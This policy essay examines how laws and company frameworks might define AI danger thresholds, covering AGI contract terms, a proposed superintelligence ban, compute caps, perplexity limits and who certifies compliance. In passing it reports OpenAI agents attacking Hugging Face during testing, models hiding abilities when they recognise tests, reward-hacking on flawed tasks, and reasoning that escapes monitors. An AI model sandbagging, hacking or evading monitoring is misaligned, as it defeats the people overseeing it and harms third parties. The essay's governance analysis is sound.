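Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft had less to lose from a declaration of AGI. It kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, and its access to research methods would end in 2030 even without a declaration. It could also pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, the contract set a measurable restriction, limits on computing power. Microsoft (2025) described these limits as far above what leading models then needed.

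With the panel, an interested party no longer decided whether AGI had been reached, but the announcement included no definition for the experts to apply. If the panel had still existed in September 2026, when OpenAI's president said AGI had arrived, it could have justified almost any answer, since the definitions Aguilera Briones compared led to conflicting verdicts on a single claim. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress its technology makes. The companies had replaced AGI's arrival with fixed dates, which are much harder to dispute. A regulator can't do the same, because nobody knows when AI will become dangerous.

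### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

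Because the preamble sets such a high threshold, the ban would not cover medical tools, chess engines or even a modest AGI. This narrow scope probably helped attract such varied signatories. It also means the ban would not address misuse, concentration of power or gradual loss of influence if weaker systems caused them.

Dean Ball, then a policy analyst, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into law. He also asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one. If the answer was to let a single official project build it, governments would have a monopoly on an immensely powerful technology, which Ball thought very dangerous. One reply is that a short public statement only has to establish what people want, and lawmakers can define terms later. Another is that engineers learn a lot about an aircraft from wind tunnels and computer models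 before it flies, so evidence from weaker AI systems might count too. If nothing short of building a superintelligence could show that it was safe, that would be a reason to keep the ban.

Another objection is that rivals would keep developing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but the statement doesn't propose that. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it applied to everyone who mattered.

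To enforce a ban on developing superintelligence, officials would have to stop a training run before they knew what it would produce. Genewein and colleagues doubt that people would recognise even a finished superintelligence, so officials would need some other measure to enforce the ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write such a ban into American law in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is close to a definition of AGI. It would make System B, the earlier example that scored at the 60th percentile on all five tasks, illegal, and might also ban today's leading models. By 23 September the sponsors had a narrower definition, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill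 to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". This definition still doesn't specify which humans or which domains, so a developer might not know whether a system is banned, and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. That condition is closer to what the sponsors fear, and it could cover a dangerous system with narrow abilities. But nobody can safely test for this capability by having an AI attempt a takeover. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

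Six days after the bill's launch, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including spam filters. Trump also asked for a proposed legal definition within 60 days. Until Congress adopts one, a law about "superintelligence" has to include its own definition.

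### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different trigger in *Keep the Future Human*. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and would regulate a system according to how many of those three properties it has to a high degree. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence. A self-driving car combines autonomy with skill at one task, and a chatbot that waits for instructions may combine generality with intelligence.

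The rules become stricter with each property. A developer whose system was strong in two would have to register it and pass independent safety audits before release. If it was strong in all three, the developer would need official approval of a safety plan before training began. Such a system would also carry strict liability, so a victim could win damages without proving negligence. As a backstop, Aguirre would prohibit any training run above 10²⁷ operations and any system running at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Governments could lift those caps by international agreement.

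This test matches the arguments about takeover better than AGI or superintelligence does, because it includes autonomy. But the rules that apply depend on how a regulator classifies a system. OpenAI's agents were highly autonomous and expert at hacking when they attacked Hugging Face. If a regulator had judged them strong in only those two properties, audits would have been required only before release, and the attack happened earlier, during internal testing. They would have needed approval before training only if the regulator had also judged them to be general. A network of specialised agents might escape the strictest rules if officials assessed each agent separately.

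### Can a rule wait for the effects?

A rule that applied only after AI had transformed society would come too late to prevent harm during the transformation. Someone would also have to prove that AI caused the change. Suppose a law taxed AI companies once AI had cut young people's employment by 10 per cent. Companies would argue in court about whether AI was responsible. Economists already disagree about whether AI caused the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

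Lawmakers could use potential impact instead, as Karnofsky's longer definition mostly does, but that turns a rule about impact into a rule about ability. They could also measure how widely a system has spread, without waiting for its effects to become clear. The EU's AI Act does this in a small way. When the European Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", it can consider the model's reach. It presumes a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Measuring spread misses dangers that arise before release, because a model still in the laboratory has no users.

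Impact works better as a trigger for policy when people agree in advance what will follow. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if they ever reached about 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Such a promise can't prevent an accident, but it can share out wealth without anyone having to predict whether profits will reach that level. Companies also have less reason to resist it while that seems remote.

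Governments may also see the prospect of a huge impact as a reason not to restrain AI. Common Dreams reports that Trump made this argument to the United Nations in September 2026, saying AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

### Counting computation

The main laws now in force use none of the three terms. Their starting point is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand. As a rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ operations.

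The EU's AI Act sets a threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold because of their abilities or reach.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later rounds of training. Developers of such models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these partly as risks that one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53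 therefore uses computation to determine which developers it covers and impact to define the risks they must assess.

Training computation is a poor guide to ability over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. This seems to be happening. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If California counts operations the same way, its rules for individual frontier models may not cover most of that year's releases from a leading developer. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher than California's threshold.

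Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then cover more and more harmless models from small firms. The EU's approach, in which a numerical threshold creates a presumption and officials can add or remove models, handles this better than a fixed threshold. But it also requires officials to make the kind of judgements that the number was meant to avoid.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

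AI companies have set thresholds for the abilities they consider most dangerous. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reached the "high" level if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and the "critical" level if it could create new ones. OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model at the high level, and while still developing one at the critical level.

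Such thresholds suit the arguments about misuse, which don't require AGI. They also give evaluators something specific to test. But a list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative abilities soon, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

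### Limits measured by perplexity

Pachocki's answer, published in November 2026, was to track a single measure that might give warning of abilities nobody had listed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gives the correct token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 at two positions has a log-perplexity of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.8. It is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss", and a lower figure is better.

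On OpenAI's main test data, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross them only after reaching some milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

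Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built a broader policy on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The policy would therefore allow superintelligence, but only within limits that could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

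Perplexity can't measure that point on its own, because it has no human baseline. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. Setting a limit relative to human ability would require a way to convert perplexity scores into performance at things people are good at, such as running a company or checking a proof, and nobody has one.

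Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss figures and raised three objections. The most important is that loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage when the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. The table uses figures from IT之家 to compare loss with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

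| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where he notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved greatly.

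According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argues that developers could cheat at almost no cost by adjusting training so that the loss figure got worse without making the model weaker. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of simulated tasks for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a badly written task may learn to cheat elsewhere.

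Test results from Anthropic's models give some support to this last objection. In automated tests for misalignment, where lower scores are better, models with more pretraining scored lower, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. He concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. This is a reason for Pachocki's limits, and one milestone he suggests for lifting them is a successor to the tools that monitor written reasoning.

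Kaplan's comparison of o3 and GPT-4.5 is a decisive argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki never proposed that and had already listed the omission of reasoning as a weakness. Pachocki also admitted that companies use different data. OpenAI's figures come from its private codebase, which rivals can't use for a fair comparison. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, of their ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Those tests are better at finding known dangers, but perplexity may give earlier warning of unknown ones.

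### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposed legislation the same month. His most specific rule limits how quickly one model may help build the next, rather than how capable AI may become. It would apply only to the leading developers, which would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to advance its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement, while still allowing researchers to use AI as an aid.

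Regulators using the waiting period would not have to decide when help becomes full automation, but they would still have to decide what "much more capable" means. On the ability index above, o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 6.5 more than o1. To avoid the wait, a company might release several small improvements instead of a large one. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, since a better way to monitor a model may also be a better way to train it.

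Amodei also proposes risk assessments, compulsory testing, independent evaluators working inside each company, and letting regulators block models whose abilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers these thresholds to caps on computation but suggests no values for them. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the rules. Casar replied that AI "too powerful for humans to control" should be banned outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Both proposals would need someone to decide which systems are too powerful.

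### Who may certify?

| Rule or proposal | Who judges whether a system has crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer notifies the Commission, which can also designate models itself |
| SB 53 | The developer, by counting its own computation |
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure |
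| Pachocki's common limits | Not specified |
| Amodei's legislation | Government agencies or licensed outside testers, with thresholds from a qualified agency |

Developers know their systems best, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavorable assessment. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. The objection to self-policing applies even to sincere promises. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work whose completion will end the delay.

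Independent auditors would help if they had common standards and enough access. In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, under which each company hires an outside auditor and sets up a board committee to oversee safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose its own auditor and, to some extent, how it is tested. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside the firms they inspect. Mowshowitz supports the idea but says companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees get, to protect trade secrets.

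A government agency could demand that access and block a release, which a hired auditor can't do. It would need staff who understand the newest systems, and legal protection from politicians who want a particular answer. An administration that has promised to "encourage" superintelligence might be reluctant to certify that a company had built something too dangerous to use. Licensed testers could measure a system, an agency could decide what the results mean, and a court could hear appeals.

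Whoever judges whether a system has crossed a threshold may be unable to decide, so a rule should also say what happens in the meantime. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for helping people make biological and other weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A law could make that the default by treating a system as over the threshold until an independent examiner finds that it isn't. Developers would then have a reason to help the examiner, whereas under the opposite default they would benefit from continued uncertainty.
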